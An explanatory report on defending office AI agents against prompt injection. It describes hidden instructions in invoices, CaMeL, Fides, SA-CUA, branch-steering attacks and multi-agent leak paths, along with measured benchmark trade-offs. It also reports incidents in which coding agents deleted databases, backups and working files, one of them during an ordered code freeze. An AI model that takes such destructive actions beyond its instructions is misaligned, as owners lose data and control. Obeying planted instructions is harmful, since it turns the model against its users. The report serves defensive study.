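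Even so, Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their plans. The published measurements cover only Claude Code, so a company that uses Claude for office work should decide for itself which tasks to leave in auto mode.

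The invoice agent would be a hard case for an automatic reviewer. An email starts each run, so the only evidence of what the company wants is standing instructions written months ago. A reviewer could reasonably block an attempt to upload the supplier list, because nothing in those instructions calls for it. But updating a supplier's status is the agent's normal job, and the update looks the same whether the supplier is real or fake. A person who sees only the proposed update can't tell either, and would have to check the register or phone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

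## Can an agent be built so that hidden instructions cannot steer it?

Some researchers expect hidden text to fool the model sometimes, so they build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm. This approach does not depend on a reviewer, whether a person or a second model, noticing that an action is wrong. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker.

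These designs give up some flexibility in return. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". An agent that follows any instruction it finds in a document will also follow those an attacker has put there.

### The Rule of Two

The simplest of these designs is a rule for developers, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

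- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, a person must approve the agent's actions, or they must pass some other reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on the lethal trifecta, but property C is broader because it includes making changes as well as sending data. The rule therefore also covers a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's bank details.

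The invoice agent has all three properties, so the finance team has to remove one or supervise the agent. The team could remove A by accepting invoices only from known suppliers, but then the agent could not process a new supplier's first invoice. The separate search agent already works without B. To restrict C, the team could have someone approve every change, as it does with the "proposed status" column, and stop the agent from opening web addresses it composed itself.

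An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. It could look up the supplier while it has web access but no private data, then permanently lose web access before it opens the database. The web text would still be in the model's input, so a person would still have to approve the agent's changes.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes or false statements in an agent's answers, and that it is poorly suited to background jobs. The rule is also imprecise because it applies to the whole session. Once the agent has read one stranger's email, all its later actions are suspect, even those the email didn't influence. More precise designs track individual pieces of data.

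### CaMeL: plan first, read later

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an agent between two models, one that plans and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads the text but has no tools. Google DeepMind built on this idea in 2025 with a system called CaMeL, which Willison (2025) describes in detail in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

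Suppose a clerk asks for Harlow Paper's address and bank details to be updated from its latest invoice. The planning model sees only this request, and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
invoice = latest_invoice("Harlow Paper")
address = ask_reader("What is the address?", invoice)
account = ask_reader("Which account should we pay?", invoice)
set_address("Harlow Paper", address)
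set_account("Harlow Paper", account)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At `ask_reader`, it gives the invoice to the reading model and stores the answer in a variable. The planning model never sees the invoice or the answer. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger, the system does not send it, because the program has no line that sends email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, concludes that an injection in such a system cannot add an action and can only make an answer wrong.

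The injection can still make the reading model return a fraudster's account number, which the last line of the program would then save. Willison's original design had this weakness. CaMeL addresses it by labeling each variable with where its value came from and who may read it, and any value computed from that variable inherits the label. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy for `set_account` could refuse any account number that came from an email, or ask a person to confirm it, while the policy for `set_address` could be more lenient.

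CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan, and that labelled data goes only where the policies allow. These guarantees hold only if the request is trustworthy, the labels are correct and the policies are sensible. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain those policies.

Because the plan exists before anything runs, software can check it in advance. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, express rules for the whole plan in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens at different times. One rule is

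AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one derived from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any plan in which untrusted text could determine who receives money or how much. If a plan breaks a rule, the software finds the path that breaks it and prompts the planning model for a new plan. A finance team could use a similar rule to require a register check before any status change.

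### What CaMeL costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that places prompt injections in simulated office and banking tools. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 attack-free runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off.

Some of the lost tasks resemble an invoice agent's work. In one, the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill it describes, but an attacker has replaced the file with a forged bill. The labels show that the payment details came from an untrusted file, but they would show the same for a genuine bill, so the policy has to block both or allow both. Garby and colleagues found that this type of attack, or disputes over how the benchmark scores an attack, accounted for the remaining failures in four independently built systems. They call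 it the "semantic limit" of these defences.

They also found a fault in how CaMeL tracks labels. When a program chooses between two branches, CaMeL updates labels only in the branch that runs, so a value that the program leaves unchanged can reveal a secret. Their own system has machine-checked proofs against this kind of error. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. It allows more tasks by letting the planner explicitly mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted. Both successful attacks used a forged payment request that the planner had marked as trusted.

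A simpler defence may be good enough for some work. In a test reported in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks and let through 2.5% of newly written attacks. Another defence completed 90% of the tasks and let through 7.5% of the attacks. All the reported attack rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 test cases, so CaMeL may have let through one attack and the other defence three. The difference in completed tasks is much less likely to be due to chance.

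CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on the median AgentDojo task it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent without defences. Developers also have to describe each tool's output format exactly, because the planner writes code to handle the output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the default tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information.

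### Fides: labels without a complete plan

Microsoft's Fides, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar labels but lets the model choose its actions one step at a time. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, such as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as the set of people who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted source is also untrusted, and information that combines two documents may go only to people who can read both.

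Microsoft gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to ask about the figures. After the agent has read both messages, the readers allowed for its reply are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the software does not let it send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. This is a direct answer to the problem of colleagues learning through an agent what they could not open themselves.

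If a tool returns text that is less trusted than the conversation so far, Fides stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can send a question about the text to a model that has no tools, and can restrict the answer to yes or no or to a fixed set of options. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it.

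Fides guarantees what the paper calls explicit secrecy, meaning that the agent cannot pass private data directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. A person who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, might still infer something about the data. As with CaMeL, the guarantee depends on correct labels.

In the AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against Fides with its policies off, and none against Fides with its policies on. But Costa and colleagues had labelled as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, so the test did not cover missing labels. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there were no attacks.

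| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | Fides with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text kept more tasks possible in every category except travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. OpenAI's stronger o1 model raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. Better models won't recover all the banking tasks, because many of those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed to block.

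### Why a screen is harder

Both systems rely on tools with named inputs that a policy can check, such as the account number in `set_account`, but a click has no comparable input. A planner also needs to know where to click, but looking at the screen would expose it to any text an attacker has placed there.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose planner cannot see the screen. Before the agent takes any action on the computer, the planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects. To look up a supplier, the program might first check for a cookie banner and click its button if there is one. It would then check for a search box and try another route if there is none. A separate vision model looks at the screen and returns descriptions or coordinates, and another model call checks whether the description matches the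 situation described in the plan. The interpreter uses the yes-or-no result to choose the branch.

The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each plan consisted of alternatives that a given run never used.

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Chrome, LibreOffice and other desktop programs. They report that it retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection. With protection, the agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28%) in a single attempt. The lower figure is more relevant to an office, where an agent that has submitted the wrong form can't try again and keep the best result. The researchers also stopped the unprotected agents after 15 steps to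 save time and money, which put those agents at a disadvantage. Claude scored 37.7% without protection under this limit, compared with a published 58.1% with more steps.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model, so stronger planners may close some of the gap. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on Fides completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it called the planner again at every step.

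### Branch steering

In the computer-use version of CaMeL, an attacker cannot make the agent do anything that isn't in the plan. But the plan contains many branches, and what appears on the screen determines which one runs. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks in which false screen content selects a permitted branch that harms the user.

In one demonstration, an advertisement was made to look like a cookie banner. The agent's plan included a step for dealing with cookie banners, so it clicked the advertisement and reached the attacker's site. Checking the page's underlying code exposed only some of these advertisements. A second model, asked to confirm the click, could not reliably tell fake banners from real ones without also rejecting harmless pages. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels could also mislead the vision model without the checks detecting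 anything abnormal.

An attacker could steer the supplier search in the same way. Its plan would need one branch for a registered company and one for a company that doesn't exist. A fraudster's page that looks like a register entry could lead the agent into the first branch, and the agent would then mark the fake supplier as registered. The labels that protect CaMeL's ordinary tools would help if they showed that the answer came from the fraudster's site, but Foerster and colleagues left out policies that use these labels because they are difficult to write for clicks.

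### Hiding only the untrusted parts of the screen

A planner that can see part of the screen has to guess less. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) cover reviews, comments and other outside content on a web page but leave the menus and buttons visible. The agent can then work step by step as usual. If it needs something from a covered area, a separate model reads the area and returns only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list.

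On ten test websites, the agents completed about as many tasks with the masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. No attack succeeded in a separate test. But the guarantee holds only if the site's owner is honest and has marked the untrusted areas correctly. That is plausible for a company register but fails for a new supplier's website, because the owner may be the fraudster.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a system that covers the whole screen by default and uncovers only areas that fixed rules identify as under the site operator's control. SA-CUA prepares these rules from the accessibility tree, the structured description of a screen that screen readers use. Accessibility trees also describe desktop programs. The agent can click and type only in uncovered areas.

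The system also addresses false answers that look valid. A separate model can read the covered areas, but the planner can't see its answer or use it in an important action until software has verified it. SA-CUA first uses trusted sources to work out what to expect, without looking at the answer, and then compares the two by fixed rules. An attacker can make this check fail, but can't use hidden instructions to change its rules. For example, a colleague's email address has to match the user's contact book. The invoice agent could check a registration number against the official register in the same way.

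Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with their own run of the computer-use version of CaMeL. They adapted two existing sets of attacks, WASP and RedTeamCUA, and wrote 78 new tasks in which the attacker substitutes a plausible value, such as the address of a lookalike sender. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner. In the first three rows, each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of the user's tasks completed. The last two rows involve no attacks and give only the share of tasks completed.

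| Test | Unprotected | CaMeL for computers | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, 42 tasks | 7.1% / 97.6% | 0% / 73.8% | 0% / 100% |
| RedTeamCUA, 65 tasks | 38.5% / 98.5% | 0% / 27.7% | 0% / 81.5% |
| Substituted values, 78 tasks | 38.5% / 60.3% | 0% / 29.5% | 0% / 69.2% |
| OSWorld, 36 tasks | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Ordinary websites, 99 tasks | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

SA-CUA did far better than the CaMeL version, but it outperformed an unprotected agent mainly under attack. On ordinary websites, it completed about half as many tasks as the unprotected agent, partly because its rules are cautious. Across 160 screens, it never revealed free text that an outsider could have written, but it also hid 62% of the trusted content when GPT-5.6-Luna prepared the rules. It used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many with caching.

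The guarantee covers manipulation by outsiders. It assumes that the websites and contacts the user has listed are trustworthy and haven't been hacked. It doesn't cover confidentiality, so the agent could still disclose private information, for example in a public post.

Seip and colleagues also ran ten of their harder attacks against Claude models without such a design, using Anthropic's computer-use service with its normal safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, while phishing emails hijacked Claude Sonnet 5 twice. With only ten attacks tested, the true attack success rate against Opus 5 could still be as high as 26%. A company that chose a restrictive design over a strong model would give up a great deal of useful work for protection against attacks that may be rare, which makes more sense for an agent that handles payments than for one that takes meeting notes.

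### What has reached office software

Microsoft has gone furthest in moving these labels from research into software. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced Fides as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for developers. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on an experimental setting in the Copilot command-line tool and on labels in GitHub's MCP server, and has built prototypes for its own mail and Teams connections. The command-line tool does not yet apply policies to every tool or to other MCP servers. All of this work is for people who build agents or write code, not for office administrators. Notion has not documented labels of this kind for its agents.

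Google has built a related design into Chrome. Nikolić and colleagues describe how a model that never sees web content checks each action Chrome's agent takes, and how Chrome keeps the agent from seeing embedded content from sites unrelated to the task.

One obstacle is that most office documents have no labels. Agent Framework treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to add one creates a security gap. A label for a whole collection can also be wrong. GitHub's MCP server marks everything in a private repository as trusted, which is reasonable for code that colleagues wrote. But the same rule would mark the supplier database as trusted, although its names and addresses came from strangers' invoices. Labelling each column or cell would be more accurate, but a colleague can still paste a supplier's email into an ordinary page. If the software treats anything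 uncertain as untrusted, most of the agent's work will soon need approval, because one untrusted item in the conversation affects every later step.

Open-ended requests are another obstacle. When Garby and colleagues told CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planner wrote a program that could use any available tool to carry out whatever instructions the file contained. With policies off, the attacker regained the control that the two-model design had removed. SA-CUA asks the user to be more specific before it starts such a task. An instruction like "deal with my supplier emails" has the same problem because the emails determine what the agent does.

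Scripts are a problem for label systems because labels work only while the software can track the data. CaMeL's interpreter accepts only a restricted form of Python for this reason. SA-CUA breaks each command into parts and rejects it if it contains a loop or an unfamiliar program. A Notion Worker can run ordinary code and contact any server, so a label system outside it could track only its inputs and outputs. To be safe, the system would have to treat anything a Worker receives as potentially public and anything it returns as untrusted. Microsoft requires an output description, a labeling function and a policy for each tool it connects through its own gateway, which would be a lot of work for a finance team that wrote a script to add up invoices.

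Every invoice goes through the same steps, so a person can write the plan once and no planning model is needed. A Worker could send each invoice's text to a model that has no tools, which would return the supplier's name, registration number, invoice number and total. The Worker would reject anything in the wrong format, look up the registration number at a register address written into its own code, and fill in the "proposed status" column. A hidden instruction could make one of the four answers wrong, but it could not make the Worker visit another site or change another column. The team would have to give up searching the supplier's own website, or leave that to the separate search agent and treat its reports as untrusted.

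## What can go wrong when every setting is correct?

Even if the invoice agent follows a fixed plan, a hidden instruction can make one of its answers wrong, and the agent will save that answer in a column it has permission to edit. An agent can also delete a file it has permission to delete, with no attacker involved. Controls on keys, addresses and network traffic don't stop either action, because neither breaks their rules. The damage depends on how soon someone notices and how much they can undo.

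### Deletions that the permissions allowed

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had Claude renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Baude recovered the files through Dropbox. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) states that this was possible only because Claude could not reach Dropbox's version history. Renumbering pages requires permission to change documents, and software often lets a program that can change a file also delete it.

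A developer who lost files in September was less fortunate, because the agent could also reach the version history. The developer had told Claude Code to copy some files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the working files. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) that Claude Code followed the pointers while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. It also deleted the stored contents of Git, which kept the files' earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. Claude Code had finished ten related tasks without trouble, so a trial run might well have missed the problem. The account rests on the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online.

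The best-known case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with one request to its cloud host, Railway (Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*). According to the newsletter AI Eng Simplified's *It took 9 seconds. Three months of data gone*, the agent was trying to remove a storage volume that it had taken to be the cause of a fault. The volume held both the database and the backups, and the agent's key allowed the deletion. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's incident record *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

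Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. It also changed its API so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours, and it is reconsidering how narrowly they can limit a key. The undo period is a good fix because it works no matter who makes the mistake and doesn't require software to judge whether a deletion is sensible.

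Alexey Grigorev drew a similar lesson after Claude Code deleted the database behind his course platform, DataTalks.Club, while removing duplicates it had created by mistake. AWS restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for faster support. He added backups, deletion protection, and a daily test that the backups could be restored. None of these measures changed the agent, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

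An untested backup may not work. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor".

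Instructions offered little protection in these cases. The developer in the September case had told the agent not to touch the originals. In July 2025, according to AI Eng Simplified, an agent from the coding company Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze". The freeze evidently had not removed the agent's ability to delete data.

These cases are weak evidence of how often office agents make such mistakes, because news reports tend to cover dramatic losses and most of these agents were working on code or servers. The invoice agent's errors would probably be harder to notice. Someone would notice a deleted supplier database that day, but the team might not find out for months that the agent had given twelve suppliers the wrong registration status.

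### False content that stays in the workspace

An attacker can cause the same kind of error deliberately. Suppose hidden text in an invoice makes the agent add a note to the supplier's row saying that a colleague has already checked the supplier by phone. When the next invoice arrives, the agent treats the note as part of the company's own records and skips the check.

Limits on outgoing data cannot stop this, because the agent only writes to a database it is supposed to update, and the next run only reads from it.

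ForcedLeak also relied on stored text, and Salesforce's fix has the same limit. It blocked the route by which the data left, but it would not have stopped the agent from following an instruction to alter other leads.

False content becomes harder to recognise as agents copy it. Notion's *Introducing Custom Agents* describes agents that answer questions in Slack and write new information back to the original source. If such an agent accepts a false claim from a Slack thread, it copies the claim to a page that colleagues and other agents trust. The page's history can show that the agent made the edit, but someone still has to work out what the agent had read.

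A changed skill can affect many tasks at once, and some of them may run outside Notion. Notion 3.8 introduced a Skills API that loads skills into GitHub so that teams can use them in ChatGPT, Claude and other tools. Restoring the original in Notion might not correct copies already in other tools. Notion also launched memory sync on 19 October 2026, as part of its plan for outside agents to use Notion as a "shared brain". A false memory saved in one product could then appear in others the user works with.

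OpenAI keeps the memory of its workspace agents more separate. An agent has one memory for each user in ChatGPT and one for each channel in Slack, and it does not combine ChatGPT memories with Slack memories. One employee's bad document therefore can't corrupt what the agent remembers for another employee in ChatGPT, though it could affect everyone in a Slack channel. OpenAI also logs each time an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory, which would help an investigator find the runs that relied on a false memory.

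Notion has published no measurements of how often planted text changes a later run. Attack success rates for a single document probably understate the risk, because a planted instruction can take effect each time an agent reads it. A model that ignored an instruction yesterday will probably ignore it today, but the same instruction may work if Auto picks a different model next week. A false statement can work without hijacking the model, because the company wants the agent to rely on its records, and an agent that accepts the note about the phone call is doing that.

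The finance team can limit this by separating what the agent writes from what it relies on. The invoice agent can write to the "proposed status" column, but its next run should read only the official one. It doesn't need to remember earlier invoices, so the team could make its memory pages and skills view-only. Each proposal should also link to the register page that supports it, so that a person can check it.

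### Several agents with reasonable permissions

Suppose the company adds two more agents. A contracts agent reads the supplier database and the private contracts and drafts a renewal letter in a column of the database. A correspondence agent emails each finished draft to the supplier. The contracts agent reads nothing directly from outsiders and cannot send anything, and the correspondence agent cannot open the contracts.

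Together, the invoice, contracts and correspondence agents complete the lethal trifecta of untrusted content, private data and external communication. Text from a fraudulent invoice could enter a supplier's row in the database and lead the contracts agent to include a competitor's prices in the draft, which the correspondence agent could then email out. The three agents communicate only through the database and never call one another, so a list of each agent's sub-agents would not reveal the connection.

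An administrator could look for such routes by drawing an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever B can read something that A can write. Data is at risk if the arrows form a path

U → … → P → … → E

where U reads text from outsiders, P can open private data and E can send something out. One agent may fill two of these roles. Among n agents there are up to n(n − 1) arrows. Notion says the company Remote runs its IT help desk on five agents, which makes 20 possible arrows. Notion also reported that Ramp had more than 300 agents, which makes over 89,000. Most of those arrows won't exist, but nobody can find the ones that do by reviewing each agent separately.

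Notion lets administrators search for every page and database an agent can access, so they could assemble the map by hand. Notion's help page describes no tool that traces a path through several agents. OpenAI gives compliance teams programmatic access to every agent's full configuration and a trace of every run, which a company could use to build the map automatically.

In *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta*, David Tsao, Notion's chief information security officer, has proposed a way to break the path. He compares an ordinary agent to a press secretary who has seen everyone's private emails and salaries and has only a policy memo saying to keep them secret. His design puts private data, untrusted text and outgoing actions in separate components that exchange only values of fixed types. Another component, the release judge, removes exact facts before an answer goes out. How much it removes depends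 on who is asking and how sensitive the source is. The agent might then write in the renewal letter that a price is above average without revealing what a competitor charges.

In a limited set of tests with OpenAI and Anthropic models, Tsao observed no leaks through the protected route, which kept 83–100% of its measured usefulness. Single agents in the matching tests leaked private facts. The design must still let through some guidance based on private data to be useful, and a patient attacker might learn more by asking many related questions. Notion has not documented this design as part of Custom Agents. For renewal letters, the finance team could get much of the benefit from a fixed template in which the agents fill in only the supplier's name, the date and that supplier's own price.

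### What the company can undo

Notion promised in its launch announcement for Custom Agents that customers could "undo anything a Custom Agent does", but this can be true only for changes inside Notion. Notion warns in its security guide that an agent with an outside connection might delete data in another service, refund a charge or place an order.

| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What may remain |
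|---|---|---|
| Changed a Notion page or row | Restore an earlier version | Decisions that people or agents based on the change |
| Deleted a Notion page | Restore it from the trash | Nothing, if someone acts before Notion purges it |
| Posted in Slack | The agent's owner deletes the message | Colleagues have read it |
| Sent an email | Send a correction | The recipient keeps the original |
| Made a payment or placed an order | Ask the bank or seller to reverse it | The money may be gone |
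| Deleted data in another service | Use that service's backups or delayed deletion | Whatever the service did not keep |

Keenan and Brackett describe the button for deleting Slack messages as a way to undo damage. It would have removed the posts to #general, but only after colleagues had a chance to read them.

Notion's built-in recovery options also expire. According to *Edit History & Trash*, an independent guide to Notion, version history goes back 7 days on the Free plan, 30 on Plus and 90 on Business, with no limit on Enterprise. Deleted pages stay in the trash for 30 days on every plan except Enterprise. A quarter can last 92 days, so a Business customer that reviews its suppliers once a quarter could find an error just after the correct version has expired.

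Notion keeps backups only to restore its own service. Notion's *Shared Responsibilities Model* says they "are not a customer-facing restore point" and cannot return a workspace to a chosen moment. If the agent spoils 300 rows, the team may have to repair them one by one. Regularly exporting the supplier database to a place the agent can't reach would be safer. But an export contains only what the exporting account can open, and importing it does not recreate the original permissions.

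### Noticing and stopping a bad run

Each Custom Agent has an Activity tab that lists its runs. Notion's *Custom Agents* explains that a user can open a failed run to see what triggered it and what the agent "thought". However, a run that saves a plausible but wrong status may not count as a failure, so nobody would have a reason to open it.

A separate audit log covers the whole workspace. Since the summer of 2026, it has included Custom Agent activity, for Enterprise customers only, such as when an agent ran, what it changed and who triggered it. The log does not include the contents of pages. It could show that the agent edited Harlow Paper's row, but an investigator would need the version history to see the new text, and the original email to find out where the text came from.

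A computer-use agent's actions are harder to review, since a list of clicks means little without the screen. Microsoft offers session replay in Copilot Studio, which combines screenshots with the type, position and time of each action. Customers can choose how long to keep the records, from seven days to indefinitely, and can leave out the screenshots. Omitting them protects confidential data on the screen, but an investigator then can't tell what the agent clicked on, only where. Notion has not documented a replay feature for its agents' computer.

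Logs also arrive too late to prevent a fast mistake. OpenAI says 99% of events appear in its compliance logs within 30 minutes, while the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Logs are more useful against slow or repeated harm, such as one wrong update per invoice.

Spending limits can stop an agent that gets stuck in a loop. Notion's *New Custom Agent controls for admins* (2026) describes a credit limit for each agent. Notion also pauses all agents when a workspace runs out of credits, and pauses a new agent that spends unusually fast. As of April 2026, OpenAI had workspace limits but no budget cap for individual agents. Spending limits only loosely limit harm, because deleting a database costs almost nothing. A limit set for an agent on an expensive model could also let it do about ten times as much work, and make about ten times as many mistakes, once it switches to the much cheaper Auto.

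The automatic pause when a workspace's credits run out does not apply to agents whose use Notion bills outside its credit system, according to Notion's *Update agent status*. The same page says that if an agent has already paused because of a credit limit, an administrator's order to disable it does not replace that pause, which suggests that the agent could start again when someone buys more credits. An administrator who suspects such an agent should first remove its access to the pages and services it could damage.

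Removing an agent's access may be a better way to stop it in an emergency than switching it off. Notion says access changes take effect immediately. Switching the agent off disables chatting, editing and triggers, which prevents new runs, but the help page doesn't specify whether a 24-hour task already under way will stop. Neither measure reverses what the agent has done, and stopping it partway through a task can leave only some rows updated.

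### Who is responsible for what

In a short table, Notion accepts responsibility for system, application and network security and for agent safety. It leaves customers responsible for passwords, data usage policies, access and outside content. The full *Shared Responsibilities Model* is more specific about issues that arise after a mistake.

| Area | Notion's part | The customer's part |
|---|---|---|
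| Recovery | Restore the service; provide trash, version history and exports | Restore its own data and keep an independent copy where its rules require one |
| Monitoring | Record events and watch Notion's own systems | Decide what is suspicious, review the log and act on it |
| Agents | Reduce prompt injection and provide controls | Choose each agent's data and tools, and review them periodically |
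| Incidents | Respond to incidents affecting Notion and notify customers | Respond within the workspace and notify regulators or individuals if necessary |

Much of this division is reasonable, because Notion cannot know whether a supplier's address is wrong or whether a contracts agent should read a particular folder. Cloud companies have long divided responsibility for security with their customers similarly. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns that gaps appear when each side assumes the other is handling something, and that customers cannot outsource risk.

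A two-column table also leaves out some of the companies involved. The invoice agent relies on Notion, a model developer and the makers of its connections. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from a framework that divides 247 control objectives among five roles, including the model provider, the application provider and the customer. Under Notion's model, the customer must confirm that each connected service meets its own requirements.

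Customers don't always have the tools to meet their responsibilities. Notion acknowledges that its tools vary by plan, but says a customer whose plan lacks a tool "remain[s] responsible for the underlying outcome". Customers on the Business plan can run Custom Agents but can't see agent activity in an audit log, so they have to check each agent's runs separately. That is manageable with one invoice agent but harder with many, and customers created more than a million Custom Agents in the first two months.

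The agents' computer is a larger gap because Notion has not documented the limits of its browser, yet customers must ensure that an agent's permissions are "scoped appropriately". Notion's help page on prompt injection mentions a control over which URLs agents can access, but not whether it covers this browser. A finance team therefore can't configure or rely on such limits, because it doesn't know whether they exist.

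The finance team could test whether turning off web access also cuts off the browser, but in its model Notion also asks customers to use the service "without attempting to circumvent or test security controls". That wording may be aimed at hackers rather than at an administrator checking whether a switch works. Notion accepts vulnerability reports and pays for some of them, so it doesn't oppose all testing. Still, the team should get Notion's written agreement first.
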